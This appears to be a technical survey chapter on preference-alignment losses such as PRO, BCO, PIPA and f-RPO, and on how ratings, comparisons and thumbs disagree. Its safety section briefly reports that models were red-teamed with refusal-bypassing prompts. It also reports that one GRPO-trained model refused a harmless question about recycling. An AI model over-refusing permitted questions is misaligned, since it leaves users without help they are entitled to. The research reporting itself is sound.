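A best policy doesn't always exist. If a response has a negative score, the label term keeps improving as the probability of that response approaches zero, while the regulariser keeps getting worse. α determines which effect dominates. Guo and colleagues prove that a best policy exists whenever α is above a threshold that depends on the data and μ.

The thumbs in the example show where the threshold comes from. A and B have the same score, so they have the same implicit reward at the optimum. Writing d for its distance above C's, the condition for A becomes

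α · (σ(d) − ½) = 1

The bracketed term is always smaller than ½, so a solution exists only if α exceeds 2. At α = 1, the value in DPO, training would keep pushing the probability of C towards zero. At α = 2.5, training would stop pushing it down when d reaches 2.20.

For pairs, Guo and colleagues show that α = 1/η² is always enough, where η is the share of μ on labelled responses. They set η to 2/3 in their experiments, so the two responses and the pool each get a third of μ, and α is 2.25. At exactly this value, the loss reduces to DPO plus the artificial ties described above.

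With α at 2.5, β at 1 and equal sampling of all three responses, the three types of label lead to these policies:

| Labels | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Comparisons | 0.632 | 0.244 | 0.124 |
| Thumbs | 0.608 | 0.365 | 0.027 |
| Ratings | 0.671 | 0.259 | 0.071 |

Training on thumbs makes B more likely, while training on comparisons makes it less likely, even with the same α, β and sampling. Training on ratings also makes B less likely, even though its score is positive. A response's score only determines how its probability changes relative to that of a response with a score of zero, and the zero-score response becomes less likely as A becomes more likely.

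### What happens to a single thumbs-up

The theory's method fails when a prompt has only one response with a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The average of one label is the label itself, so subtracting it from a thumbs-up gives ½ − ½ = 0, and a thumbs-down also gives 0. NCA loses the information in single labels for a similar reason. The binary version of PRO avoids this by using +½ or −½ directly, without the subtraction.

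The proofs assume scores that average to zero, so they don't strictly cover this version. For one labelled response, the uncentred score changes the condition for the optimum only by a factor equal to the pool's probability, which is practically 1. Omitting the subtraction matters more because it was the only step that accounted for how good the other responses to the prompt are. Without it, the target for a thumbs-up is the same for every prompt, a flaw that UNA shares.

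The other departure from the theory concerns the pool's implicit reward:

r̂(pool) = β log[(1 − π(y|x)) / (1 − πref(y|x))]

If a labelled text has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, a small training step leaves that probability almost exactly zero. Guo and colleagues confirmed this in preliminary tests and then set the pool's reward to 0 in every experiment they report. The approximation is sound for texts of ordinary length but would be poor for one-word answers, which can have a probability of 0.5 or more.

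With the pool's reward at 0, the hyper response drops out of the calculation. What remains is a pull on the implicit reward of each labelled response towards zero. Writing r for r̂(y) and s for the label, the main loss for one thumb becomes, apart from a constant,

−s · r + α · KL(½ ‖ σ(r))

Its slope is −s + α(σ(r) − ½), which is zero when

σ(r) = ½ + s/α

The experiments use α = 2.5 by default, so the target for the implicit reward r is 0.85 for a thumbs-up, where σ(r) = 0.7, and −0.85 for a thumbs-down. If α is 1 or less, there is no finite target. This α already includes the factor η(1 − η) from the general formula, which is at most a quarter, so 2.5 corresponds to an α of at least 10 in that formula.

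In the appendix that lists the losses used in the experiments, β multiplies both terms instead of only the label term. That would change the condition to σ(r) = ½ + s/(αβ). For a thumbs-up, the right-hand side is 2.5 when β is 0.1 and about 67 when β is 0.003. Since σ(r) can't exceed 1, no optimum would exist at either setting. The extra β is probably a misprint, because according to another appendix α alone sets the maximum strength of the regulariser's pull, which agrees with the main formula. But a developer who copies the loss with the extra β would get a much weaker regulariser.

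The same identity that splits the DPO loss also puts the single-thumb loss in a more familiar form:

−α · [q log σ(r) + (1 − q) log σ(−r)], with q = ½ + s/α

This is cross-entropy with labels of 0.7 and 0.3 instead of 1 and 0, a technique called label smoothing. At α = 1, the labels are 1 and 0, and the formula is exactly the cross-entropy loss that UNA uses for thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. So although PRO and UNA are derived differently, on a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down they differ only in how much they soften the label.

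Softening the labels gives the implicit reward a finite target, but training may never reach it. On Anthropic-HH, the binary version worked best with β at 0.003. A target of 0.85 then requires the log-probability of a good response to rise by about 280. A response whose log-probability is −150 under the reference model can rise by at most 150, because no probability can exceed 1. At this setting, the loss therefore keeps pushing up the probability of many good responses until training ends.

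The coefficient on log π(y|x) is bounded in PRO but not in online UNA with plain squared error. For a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down label at α = 2.5, its size in PRO never exceeds 1.75β. Because of this bound, Guo and colleagues propose testing PRO in online reinforcement learning. They also expect it to produce more varied answers, since the regulariser grows without limit as the probability of a response approaches zero. All of their experiments used fixed datasets, so both ideas are untested.

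### Results on pairs and binary labels

The main comparison used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model after supervised fine-tuning. From UltraFeedback's four rated answers per prompt, Guo and colleagues took the highest-rated as the preferred response and a random other one as the rejected response. For KTO and the binary version of PRO, they separated the same pairs and labelled each preferred response good and each rejected response bad. They ran each method at several values of β, and the results below are the best for each.

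AlpacaEval 2 win rates are adjusted for answer length. The six-task average covers IFEval, TruthfulQA, mathematics, two sets of science questions (ARC and GPQA) and HellaSwag, which tests common sense. The last column leaves out IFEval.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench | IFEval | Six-task average | Without IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before alignment | 8.69 | 4.87 | 2.40 | 31.21 | 36.97 |
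| DPO | 18.36 | 5.52 | 19.22 | 36.85 | 40.38 |
| KTO | 17.39 | 5.98 | 25.69 | 36.36 | 38.50 |
| NCA | 17.21 | 6.03 | 26.43 | 37.27 | 39.44 |
| PRO, pairs | 20.21 | 6.06 | 29.02 | 38.59 | 40.50 |
| PRO, binary labels | 20.46 | 6.06 | 30.13 | 38.31 | 39.95 |

PRO is at or near the top in every column, and a single family of losses matches methods designed for one label type. But the margins are modest. On AlpacaEval 2 without the length adjustment, DPO scores 19.80 and PRO on pairs scores 19.56, so PRO's advantage on that benchmark comes from winning about as often with shorter answers. Its lead over DPO on the six tasks comes almost entirely from IFEval. The starting model's IFEval score of 2.40 is oddly low, given that Wang and colleagues measured 23.22 for the base version of Mistral 7B. The scoring setup may have understated what the model could already do.

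Training on the binary labels worked about as well as training on the pairs they came from. This fits the earlier evidence that breaking up pairs often reduces performance only slightly, but it doesn't show how well PRO would work with real thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, since each prompt still had one good and one bad response.

### Response length, and why KTO's answers grew

The most direct evidence on likelihood underdetermination comes from tracking implicit rewards during the Mistral model's training. Under DPO, the implicit rewards of preferred responses rose and then fell steadily. Under PRO and NCA, they stayed positive throughout, as the theory predicts for PRO.

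Guo and colleagues also use response length as an indirect sign, because aligned models often learn to write longer answers that are no better. They trained Pythia-6.9B, an open model, on Anthropic-HH with β at 0.1 for every method. They used DeepSeek-V3, another language model, to judge its answers against the preferred responses in the dataset. DPO's answers became much longer during training, and its win rate dropped substantially. With both the pairwise and the binary version of PRO, length and win rate stayed close to their values at the first evaluation.

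The judge had to pick the response that was "more helpful, harmless and concise", so longer answers would lose some comparisons for length alone. The falling win rate is therefore not independent evidence that DPO's answers became less useful. One published example does look worse in ways other than length. When asked for books about marriage, the DPO model listed several near-identical titles, some apparently invented.

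The average length of KTO's answers also rose, from 113.6 to 235.6, and its win rate fell by 6.64%. Likelihood underdetermination cannot be the direct cause, because KTO compares each response separately with a reference point. Guo and colleagues suspect that the cause is KTO's two-sided saturation, which can leave the gradient too small to recover good responses that have become unlikely under the policy.

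The numbers make this plausible. At β = 0.1, an implicit reward 5 below the reference point corresponds to a drop of 50 in log-probability (ignoring z₀), which a 100-token reply reaches if each token becomes about 39% less likely. KTO's coefficient is then below 0.01β, while that of PRO's single-thumb loss is 1.73β. But Guo and colleagues did not test whether changing KTO's saturation removes the extra length, so the cause remains a hypothesis. Length is also a weak test of underdetermination, because KTO's replies grew longer even though KTO is not underdetermined.

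### Very few good or bad labels

In a harder test, Guo and colleagues discarded 99% of the good responses in Anthropic-HH and kept all the bad ones. They gave the remaining good responses more weight so that good and bad counted equally overall, and began with the β that had worked best for each method on the full data. The binary version of PRO then won only 5.57% of comparisons and KTO 22.56%, and both models produced repeated and meaningless tokens. Raising β by a factor of 10 or 100 did not fix this.

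Raising α did:

| Data | α = 2.5 | α = 10 | α = 17.5 | α = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of good responses kept | 5.57 | 35.24 | 57.21 | 52.02 |
| 1% of bad responses kept | 48.87 | 50.64 | 47.83 | 47.94 |

Guo and colleagues explain that β sets how quickly the regulariser's pull grows with distance from the reference model, while α sets its maximum strength. If many bad labels push the policy far from the reference model, only a larger α can counteract them.

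The targets for a thumbs-down support this explanation. At β = 0.3 and α = 2.5, training should stop once a bad response is 17 times less likely. At β = 0.003 and α = 17.5, it should stop only when the response is more than 10¹⁶ times less likely, yet the policy trained with these settings did far better. The maximum pull can therefore explain the recovery, but the target cannot. Bounding the coefficient might help in online training, but it hurts here because the bound on the pull is too low at α = 2.5.

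The best result, 57.21%, is higher than the 53.37% that PRO reached on the full dataset. But the full-data run set α to 2.5, so some of the gain probably comes from tuning α. KTO has no equivalent setting, and the experiment doesn't show how KTO would do with another form of regularisation. When bad responses were rare, KTO won 48.33% of comparisons, almost the same as PRO. Most of PRO's advantage comes when nearly all labels are bad, and there it depends on choosing α well.

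### Ratings

For ratings, Guo and colleagues compared PRO only with NCA. They trained both on the original UltraFeedback scores, with either two or four responses per prompt. On the same six tasks, PRO averaged 38.24 with two responses and 39.11 with four, while NCA averaged 37.79 and 38.41. With four responses, most of the difference comes from TruthfulQA, where PRO scored 49.45 and NCA 45.78. On the other five tasks, PRO averaged 37.04 and NCA 36.94.

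PRO averaged 38.59 when it was trained only on the order of two responses, and slightly less, 38.24, when it was trained on two rated responses, so the size of the rating gap brought no visible benefit. The improvement with four responses could come from the additional examples alone, just as DPO improved when Chen and colleagues gave it three pairs per prompt instead of one.

The general formula subtracts the average rating for a prompt, so, like NCA, it ignores the overall level of the ratings. But the size of the scores matters more than in NCA, where a softmax turns any ratings into valid weights. With four responses and α = 2.5, the loss has a finite optimum only if every score lies between −2 and 2. In describing the rating loss, Guo and colleagues don't say how they scaled UltraFeedback's scores, so it is unclear whether their experiments met this condition.

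### One formula, three separate runs

PRO comes close to a shared loss because it turns every type of label into a score in the same formula. Guo and colleagues have not yet demonstrated training on a mix of label types. In their May 2025 paper, each run used one type, and all the binary labels came from pairs. In their NeurIPS 2025 abstract, they claimed better results than existing methods across all three types but mentioned no run that combined them.

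The formula scores a response from either comparisons or pointwise labels, but has no rule for a response that has both, as could happen in a combined run. In the example, B's comparisons give a score of −0.03, while its thumbs-up gives +0.33, or +0.50 without centring. A developer could average the two scores, but would have to decide how much weight to give a thumbs-up relative to a comparison, and neither the theorem nor the experiments establish that weight.

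## Can labels define good and bad distributions instead of rewards?

UNA and PRO turn each label into a number and fit the policy to it. Other methods use labels only to sort responses into good and bad groups, then train the policy to separate the two. This suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, which already divide responses this way. Ratings and rankings need an extra rule for which responses count as good.

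### The implicit reward as a classifier

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, train the policy as a classifier that predicts whether a response has a good label. Their method, BCO, takes the predicted probability to be σ(r̂(y) − δ), where δ is one threshold for the whole dataset. The loss is

L_BCO = −log σ(r̂(y) − δ) if the label is good

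L_BCO = −log σ(δ − r̂(y)) if the label is bad

With δ at zero, this is the cross-entropy loss that UNA used for binary labels a few months later.

The link to DPO appears when a prompt has one good response y₁ and one bad response y₂. Write a for r̂(y₁) − δ and b for δ − r̂(y₂). The two losses are then

DPO: log(1 + e^(−(a+b)))

BCO: log(1 + e^(−a) + e^(−b) + e^(−(a+b)))

BCO's loss has two extra positive terms, so it is an upper bound on DPO's. The bound holds for any threshold δ because δ cancels out of a + b. It is tightest when δ lies halfway between the two implicit rewards. Jung and colleagues therefore set δ halfway between the average implicit rewards of good and bad responses, an adjustment they call the reward shift.

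The shift helps when all prompts have similar reward levels, but a single threshold cannot replace a separate constant for each prompt. For a pair with implicit rewards of 2 and 1, a δ of 1.5 has the same effect as the drop in scores described earlier, lowering the loss from 1.44 to 0.95. If the dataset also contains a pair with rewards of −1 and −2, the formula gives a δ of zero, and both pairs have a loss of 1.44 although the policy ranks both correctly.

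Minimising an upper bound on DPO's loss can also lead to a different policy. If people compare responses A and B only with each other and prefer A 80% of the time, DPO converges to an implicit reward difference of 1.39. BCO converges to 2.77 because it fits the good-label rates of A (80%) and B (20%) separately.

The shift δ avoids one problem with KTO's reference point z₀, which can never be negative. On responses drawn from the reference model, the average implicit reward is −β · KL(πref ‖ π), so it falls below zero as the policy moves away from that model. Jung and colleagues argue that KTO's floor at zero hinders training, whereas δ can fall with the average.

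BCO was tested on four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On preference pairs, it performed about as well as DPO. For HelpSteer2, responses with a helpfulness score of 4 were labelled good and all others bad, while DPO was trained on pairs made from the same scores. BCO beat DPO with all four models, and KTO beat DPO only with the smaller ones. The labels and pairs preserved different information from the scores. Scores of 3 and 1 became a preference for DPO but two identical bad labels for BCO. DPO treated a pair scored 4 and 3 the same as a pair scored 2 and 1, whereas BCO's labels distinguished them.

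Another group, Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026), later compared the methods in *f-GRPO and Beyond* using safety data, in which refusing a harmful request was good and complying was bad. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with each method and attacked it with prompts designed to bypass its refusals. The attacks succeeded 14.3% of the time after BCO, 21.3% after KTO and 37.2% after DPO. Good and bad responses are unusually distinct in such data, so the ranking may not carry over to ordinary chat.

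### What one unpaired label can contribute

BCO can learn from a prompt with one response and one thumb. But a label may reflect the prompt as much as the response, as the ratio that the classifier estimates makes clear:

p(x, y | good) / p(x, y | bad) = [p(x | good) / p(x | bad)] · [p(y | x, good) / p(y | x, bad)]

The first factor measures how much more often the prompt appears in examples labeled good than in those labeled bad. Only the second factor depends on the response, which is what the policy controls. If users ask hard questions and mostly dislike the answers, the first factor is small for those questions, and training may lower the probability of even a decent answer.

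An earlier version of the BCO paper corrected for this by multiplying the loss on each bad label by an estimate of the first factor. If a type of prompt appears nine times as often among bad labels as among good ones, its bad labels get a weight of one ninth. A small text-embedding model and a set of simple classifiers estimate the ratio from the prompts alone.

Jung and colleagues imitated a log of user feedback by keeping only one model's responses from UltraFeedback and labelling those with the top helpfulness score good and the rest bad. They trained StableLM, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, and compared its answers with GPT-3.5-Turbo's. Its win rate was 12.18% with the plain classifier, 13.75% with the reward shift, 14.84% with the prompt weights and 16.16% with both. The gains are small, but this setup is closer to real thumbs-up and thumbs-down data than most experiments with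 binary labels, where every prompt has both a good and a bad response. The revised paper defines BCO without the prompt weights.

A single thumbs-up or thumbs-down shows whether to make a response more or less likely. Together with labels on similar prompts, it also gives some evidence about what people like. It can't show whether another answer would have been better or how far to move the policy.

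### PIPA learns how often each prompt gets a good answer

Prior-Informed Preference Alignment, or PIPA (Wang, Li and Liu, 2025), estimates how likely a response to prompt x is to be y, given that the response is good. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the good responses estimates this too, but ignores the bad ones. PIPA also uses the bad responses, by assuming that some of the information required for the estimate is known in advance. This information, called the prior, comes from a frozen language model.

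One version, PIPA-M, assumes that good and bad responses together follow the prior. Bayes' rule then gives

p(good | x, y) = π(y|x) · g(x) / πprior(y|x)

Here g(x) is the share of responses to the prompt x that are good. An extra output on the policy's network learns to predict this share. The loss is −log p(good | x, y) for a good response and −log(1 − p(good | x, y)) for a bad one.

Suppose that, in the running example, the reference model is the prior and the labelled responses come from it. Users like A and B, so the share of good responses, g(x), is 0.8. The best policy gives A 0.625, B 0.375 and C zero, which is the reference model with its bad answers removed. Each good response becomes 1.25 times as likely. If only a tenth of the reference model's responses were good, each good response would become ten times as likely. Dividing by g(x) makes the probabilities add up to one, so g(x)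 acts as the partition function.

The other version, PIPA-N, assumes that only the bad responses follow the prior. Its log-odds for a good label are log(π(y|x)/πprior(y|x)) + log(g(x)/(1 − g(x))). For whole responses, this is BCO with β = 1 and a separate learned threshold for each prompt. The assumption is wrong in the example, where C is the only bad response but the reference model writes A half the time. The PIPA paper shows that DPO and KTO make the same assumption about bad responses but set the share of good ones by a rule instead of learning it.

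Learning the share g(x) makes single labels ambiguous again. If a prompt has only one label, the network can fit it perfectly without any change to the policy by setting g(x) to 1 for a thumbs-up or 0 for a thumbs-down. As with DRO's value network, the method depends on the network predicting g(x) from similar prompts instead of memorising it.

The experiments used solutions to mathematics problems, labeled for correctness. In practice, PIPA applies its formulas to each token, with g depending on the text so far, and gives every token the label of the whole answer. The results below are the percentages of problems that DeepSeek and Qwen models with 7 billion parameters solved.

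| Method | Data | GSM8K, DeepSeek | GSM8K, Qwen | MATH, DeepSeek | MATH, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairs | 68.39 | 67.17 | 46.94 | 47.78 |
| KTO | Unpaired | 76.04 | 64.44 | 46.72 | 47.08 |
| PIPA-M | Unpaired | 79.08 | 74.75 | 51.04 | 52.78 |
| PIPA-N | Unpaired | 80.97 | 74.22 | 52.22 | 52.00 |

PIPA clearly performs best, although Wang and colleagues left β at 0.1 for DPO and KTO while tuning the learning rate for every method. Even in the unpaired setting, the full dataset often contained both correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem, which makes g much easier to learn than from a chat log.

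Learning the share g seems to matter. With g fixed at 0.5, one version's score fell from 78.24 to 73.54 on GSM8K and from 51.82 to 47.92 on MATH. The priors are harder to justify, because both versions used a model fine-tuned on correct solutions, which matches neither assumption. With priors trained to fit the assumptions better, all four scores dropped slightly. The statistical derivation may therefore explain less of PIPA's success than the extra output does.

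PIPA splits pairs into separate examples and can use scalar labels only after a cut-off makes them binary. In some of its data, each step of a solution had a score from −1 to 1. The team counted steps in wrong answers as correct if they scored at least 0.5, so steps scoring 0.5 and 1 received the same label.

### Separating two distributions

Treating alignment as a contest between good and bad distributions gives a general recipe for such losses. Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, start from a standard formula for f-divergences, a family of measures of how far apart two distributions are:

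D_f(good ‖ bad) = max over T of { E_good[T(y)] − E_bad[f*(T(y))] }

T gives each response a number. The convex function f determines which divergence the formula measures, and f* is a function derived from f, its convex conjugate. Replacing T with h(r̂(y)), for some increasing function h, turns the search for the best T into training for the policy:

L = −E_good[h(r̂(y))] + E_bad[f*(h(r̂(y)))]

Haldar and colleagues prove that BCO estimates the Jensen–Shannon divergence in this way and that KTO estimates total variation, treating their reference points as constants. Converting the example's comparisons to binary labels gives A 17 good labels out of 20, B 9 and C 4. With δ at zero, BCO's targets are the logarithms of the good-to-bad ratios, which are 1.73, −0.20 and −1.39. Total variation depends only on whether a response appears more often in the good group or the bad group, so it pushes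 A up and B and C down without limit.

The proof assumes that implicit rewards can take any values, but a policy's probabilities must add up to one. At β = 1, BCO's targets would require probabilities of 2.83, 0.25 and 0.05. UNA has the same problem, and a shared δ can correct it for one prompt but not for all.

Good/bad labels could already be used without this theory. The 2026 paper on f-GRPO extends the theory to scalar rewards by building on GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement-learning method that generates several responses to each prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. In f-GRPO, responses above the group's average count as good and the rest as bad, and those further from the average get more weight. The example's three ratings average 0.67, so B, at 0.75, is good, but without C the average would be 0.875 and B would be bad. If a group has only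 one response, its reward equals the average, so the policy learns nothing from it.

Six versions of f-GRPO, each used to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, scored between 61.2% and 61.9% on MATH500, a set of competition math problems, compared with 60.6% for GRPO. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so this experiment did not test graded ratings.

A companion loss, f-HAL, trains on preference pairs and rewards in the same run, weighting the pairs by λ and the rewards by 1 − λ. A reward model supplied the scores for the safety task. The measure below averages resistance to attacks and general ability, and each number is the mean over six divergences.

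| Training signal | Qwen 7B | Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs only | 58.3 | 48.4 |
| Rewards only | 45.1 | 30.0 |
| Both, equal weight | 59.9 | 47.2 |

Preference pairs protect against a poor reward model. Under GRPO, the smaller model even refused to explain how recycling reduces a carbon footprint. Adding rewards to the pairs made little difference. The reward model was also trained on human preferences, so its scores were not independent ratings.

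### From ratings to ranks

f-RPO applies the same recipe to a ranked list of k responses to one prompt. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, let each response count as good when compared with those below it and as bad when compared with those above it:

L_f-RPO = −Σᵢ ρ(i) · [h(r̂ᵢ) − Σ_{j>i} q(j|i) · f*(h(r̂ⱼ))]

The responses are ranked from best (i = 1) to worst (i = k). The weight ρ(i) is proportional to k − i, so higher-ranked responses count more as good. The weight q(j|i) is proportional to j − i, so responses ranked further below response i count more as bad. In the example, A has a good weight of 2/3 and no bad weight, B has a good weight of 1/3 and a bad weight of 2/9, and C has only a bad weight, of 7/9. With total variation, the first update therefore pushes A up six times as hard as B, and pushes C down seven times as hard as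 it pushes B up.

With two responses, the better one counts as good and the other as bad, and f-RPO becomes the pairwise divergence loss. Unlike DPO, this loss has a separate term for each response. It is a pointwise loss, like those that Gorbatovski and colleagues found weaker on pairs, though they did not test it.

Haldar and colleagues prove that the best implicit rewards never reverse the true ranking, but these rewards can be tied. With total variation, every response more typical of the good distribution than of the bad one has the same infinite reward at the optimum. Any ordering this version learns among those responses must come from stopping training before the optimum.

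Five configurations of four models answered UltraFeedback prompts, and a reward model scored the answers. The team converted the scores to ranks and trained on 1,675 prompts. They then measured the Spearman correlation between each policy's length-adjusted probabilities and the reward model's ranking on new prompts. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. PL-DPO extends DPO to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining response.

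| Method | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before alignment | 0.031 | −0.043 | 0.439 |
| DPO on pairs | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.448 |
| PL-DPO on rankings | 0.113 | 0.047 | 0.453 |
| f-RPO, total variation | 0.149 | 0.129 | 0.486 |
| f-RPO, reverse KL | 0.165 | 0.154 | 0.483 |

Most of the improvement over DPO comes from changing the loss. Moving from pairs to rankings within the DPO family adds at most 0.014, while moving from PL-DPO to the better f-RPO version adds between 0.03 and 0.11. All methods used the same learning rate and β, so some of that difference may be because those settings suited f-RPO. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the total-variation version picked the top response 28.4% of the time, less often than the untrained model (29.3%).

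The quality of the generated answers supports f-RPO more strongly. On AlpacaEval prompts, the total-variation version won 94.8% of comparisons against the untrained 3-billion-parameter Llama model, while PL-DPO won 68.9%. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 55.3% and 48.6%. These win rates are not adjusted for answer length.

f-RPO keeps the order of ratings and discards the distances between them. A list of thumbs leaves A and B tied, and a single rating gives no ranking at all. The experiment did use the distances once, to remove prompts on which neighbouring scores were tied or less than 0.5 apart. That filter left 2,279 of 3,854 prompts for training and testing combined, so the method has yet to face the close calls common in human ratings. Haldar and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the raw scores, which leaves the cost of discarding the distances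 unmeasured.

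## Do the three kinds of label measure the same thing?

Objectives that accept several kinds of label usually assume that comparisons, thumbs-ups and ratings all measure how good a response is. UNA trains the same implicit reward on all three, and PRO uses a thumbs-up where its theory requires a win rate. If people judge something different when they compare responses than when they rate them, a single objective averages the two judgments.

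As the first section showed, rescaling the ratings in the running example cannot reproduce the preference rates. Each preference rate p implies a reward gap equal to its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). We can see how large the mismatch is by dividing this reward gap by the rating gap for each pair. If ratings measured the same reward in different units, the result would be the same for every pair.

| Pair | Preference rate | Log-odds | Rating gap | Log-odds ÷ rating gap |
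|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 1.39 | 0.25 | 5.5 |
| A over C | 90% | 2.20 | 0.75 | 2.9 |
| B over C | 70% | 0.85 | 0.50 | 1.7 |

The last column varies by more than a factor of three. Chance could explain the mismatch if each pair had only ten judgements, but not if each had a thousand.

### How one opinion can produce conflicting labels

The mismatch can arise even when raters agree about quality. Suppose two raters both think A is better than B and B is better than C. The lenient rater gives the three responses 1, 1 and 0.5, and the strict rater gives them 1, 0.5 and 0. The averages are 1, 0.75 and 0.25, the same as the ratings in the example. Because the scale stops at 1, the lenient rater can't score A above B, which shrinks the gap between their averages, but both raters would still pick A in a direct comparison. If the lenient rater scores only C and the strict rater scores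 only B, the two responses tie at 0.5, although both raters prefer B.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels depend on how good a response must be for a person to approve of it. Suppose everybody agrees with the example's ratings. If everybody approves of anything rated above 0.5, A and B both get 100% approval. If the threshold is 0.9, only A does. If people's thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, A gets 100% and B gets 75%. The gap in approval between A and B can therefore be 0, 25 or 100 percentage points, even though people rate the responses the same way in each case.

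A five-point rating works like four such thresholds, and raters may not space them evenly. In the example, A is one step above B, and B is two steps above C. The ratings match the comparisons only if the top step covers a reward gap of 1.39 and the two steps below it cover about 0.42 each. That could happen if raters give high scores so readily that good and excellent responses end up one step apart.

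The other response in a comparison can also change what people notice. People may miss a factual error in B when they see B alone, but notice it when B appears next to A, which gets the fact right. If B and C contain the same error, a comparison between them may depend on style instead. The three preference rates would then reflect different qualities, and rescaling the ratings could not reproduce them.

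### When people rate and compare the same responses

Bansal and colleagues tested whether ratings and pairwise comparisons agree, using responses by Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-tuned model. Thirteen Mechanical Turk workers rated single responses from 1 to 7, and thirteen others compared the same responses in pairs and could answer "equal". The researchers converted the ratings to preferences and checked them against the direct comparisons on 500 pairs. The two disagreed on 59.4% of the pairs. GPT-3.5-Turbo did both tasks for 42,000 pairs, and its ratings and comparisons disagreed on 58.0%.

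These disagreement figures include pairs with a tie in one format and a preference in the other. The full breakdown, in per cent of pairs, is less worrying.

| Ratings and comparisons | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same preference | 27.3 | 14.3 |
| Tie in both | 13.3 | 27.7 |
| Tie in the ratings only | 27.5 | 29.7 |
| Tie in the comparisons only | 17.5 | 19.4 |
| Opposite preferences | 14.2 | 8.9 |

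Opposite preferences are a small share of the total, but they make up over a third of the pairs for which both formats yielded a winner, compared with the half expected from random labels.

It is less clear that the format causes the conflict. Bansal and colleagues also measured how often one worker's comparisons matched the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie. They matched 62.7% of the time. Scored the same way, the ratings matched the comparisons 63.1% of the time, so raters agreed with comparers about as often as one comparer agreed with the others. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the ratings combined several people's judgements and should be less noisy than one person's. Still, much of the 59.4% probably comes from pairs that are hard to judge in any format.

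People also change their own answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later and chose the same response 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. With labels this unstable, ratings and comparisons would often conflict even if one could be converted perfectly into the other.

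Bansal and colleagues' results also suggest that seeing responses together or separately may matter more than giving ratings or preferences. When annotators rated both responses in a pair side by side, the preferences implied by their ratings disagreed with those implied by separate ratings on 58% of 500 pairs. Both sets of labels were ratings, so the format cannot explain the difference. The researchers think that people attend to different qualities when they see two responses together, though noise could again explain part of the difference.

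Some written explanations support this view. In one case, people comparing two responses chose the denser one and found the other dull, while people rating them marked the denser one down for not following the instructions. The paper's abstract describes the reverse pattern, in which raters favour density and comparers favour accuracy, so neither format seems reliably better at catching errors.

The feedback format used for evaluation also affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses to new prompts. When people compared the chosen responses with those of an older OpenAI model, the comparison-trained reward model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained one by 5.3. When people rated the responses instead, the gains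 were 4.3 points for the comparison-trained model and 5.0 for the rating-trained one. That 0.7-point difference is too small to mean much on 553 prompts, but the large advantage of training on comparisons disappeared. An evaluation that uses only comparisons, as AlpacaEval does, may therefore favour methods trained on comparisons.

### Different raters, different scales

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the same people rate and compare paintings rather than text. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three categories, rated 50 paintings per category from 1 to 5. After two days' rest, they compared the paintings in pairs. Bansal's study used separate groups of human raters and comparers, although Zhao, Lin and colleagues describe it as using the same people for both tasks.

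The specialists could consult reference paintings for each score throughout the rating task, but their average ratings still ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One specialist gave extreme scores (1 or 5) 10% of the time, and another did so 81% of the time. Some of this spread may come from differences between the categories. When Zhao and colleagues converted the ratings to preferences, all five specialists agreed on 28.7% of pairs, compared with 42.4% for direct comparisons. The comparisons took about 108 hours in total, and the ratings took 7.

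Correcting for how each person uses the rating scale does not always resolve disagreement. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) analyses three annotators who rated the same outputs of eight text-generation systems, with average ratings of 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. Krippendorff's α, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.014. The correlations between the annotators' ratings, which are unaffected by differences in average or spread, were only 0.17 to 0.18. The annotators also favoured different systems. Subtracting each person's average would bring their ratings closer together without making them agree about quality.

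Language models that act as judges can also give scores that conflict with their own comparisons. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) asked models to score responses from 1 to 5 and also to compare them, on 10,800 pairs. The scores and comparisons conflicted on 28.0% of pairs for GPT-4o and 23.3% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, again counting ties. To recover distinctions lost in rounding, the researchers switched to a 100-point scale and averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge assigned to it. The conflicts fell to 22.6% and 14.9%, so the coarse scale explains about a fifth of GPT-4o's conflicts and a third of Llama's.

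These rates are about half of what Bansal and colleagues found for GPT-3.5-Turbo, but the two studies used different responses as well as different judges. Alpaca generated all the responses in the older study, while those in *TrustJudge* came from models of varying ability and were probably easier to tell apart. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that close pairs dominate measures of a judge's inconsistency, so a conflict rate means little unless we know how close the pairs were.

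### Who leaves a thumb

Paid annotators label whatever responses they receive, but users of a chat product choose whether to click. Most of the thumbs experiments in earlier sections could not show the effects of this choice, because the researchers made the labels from ratings or comparisons.

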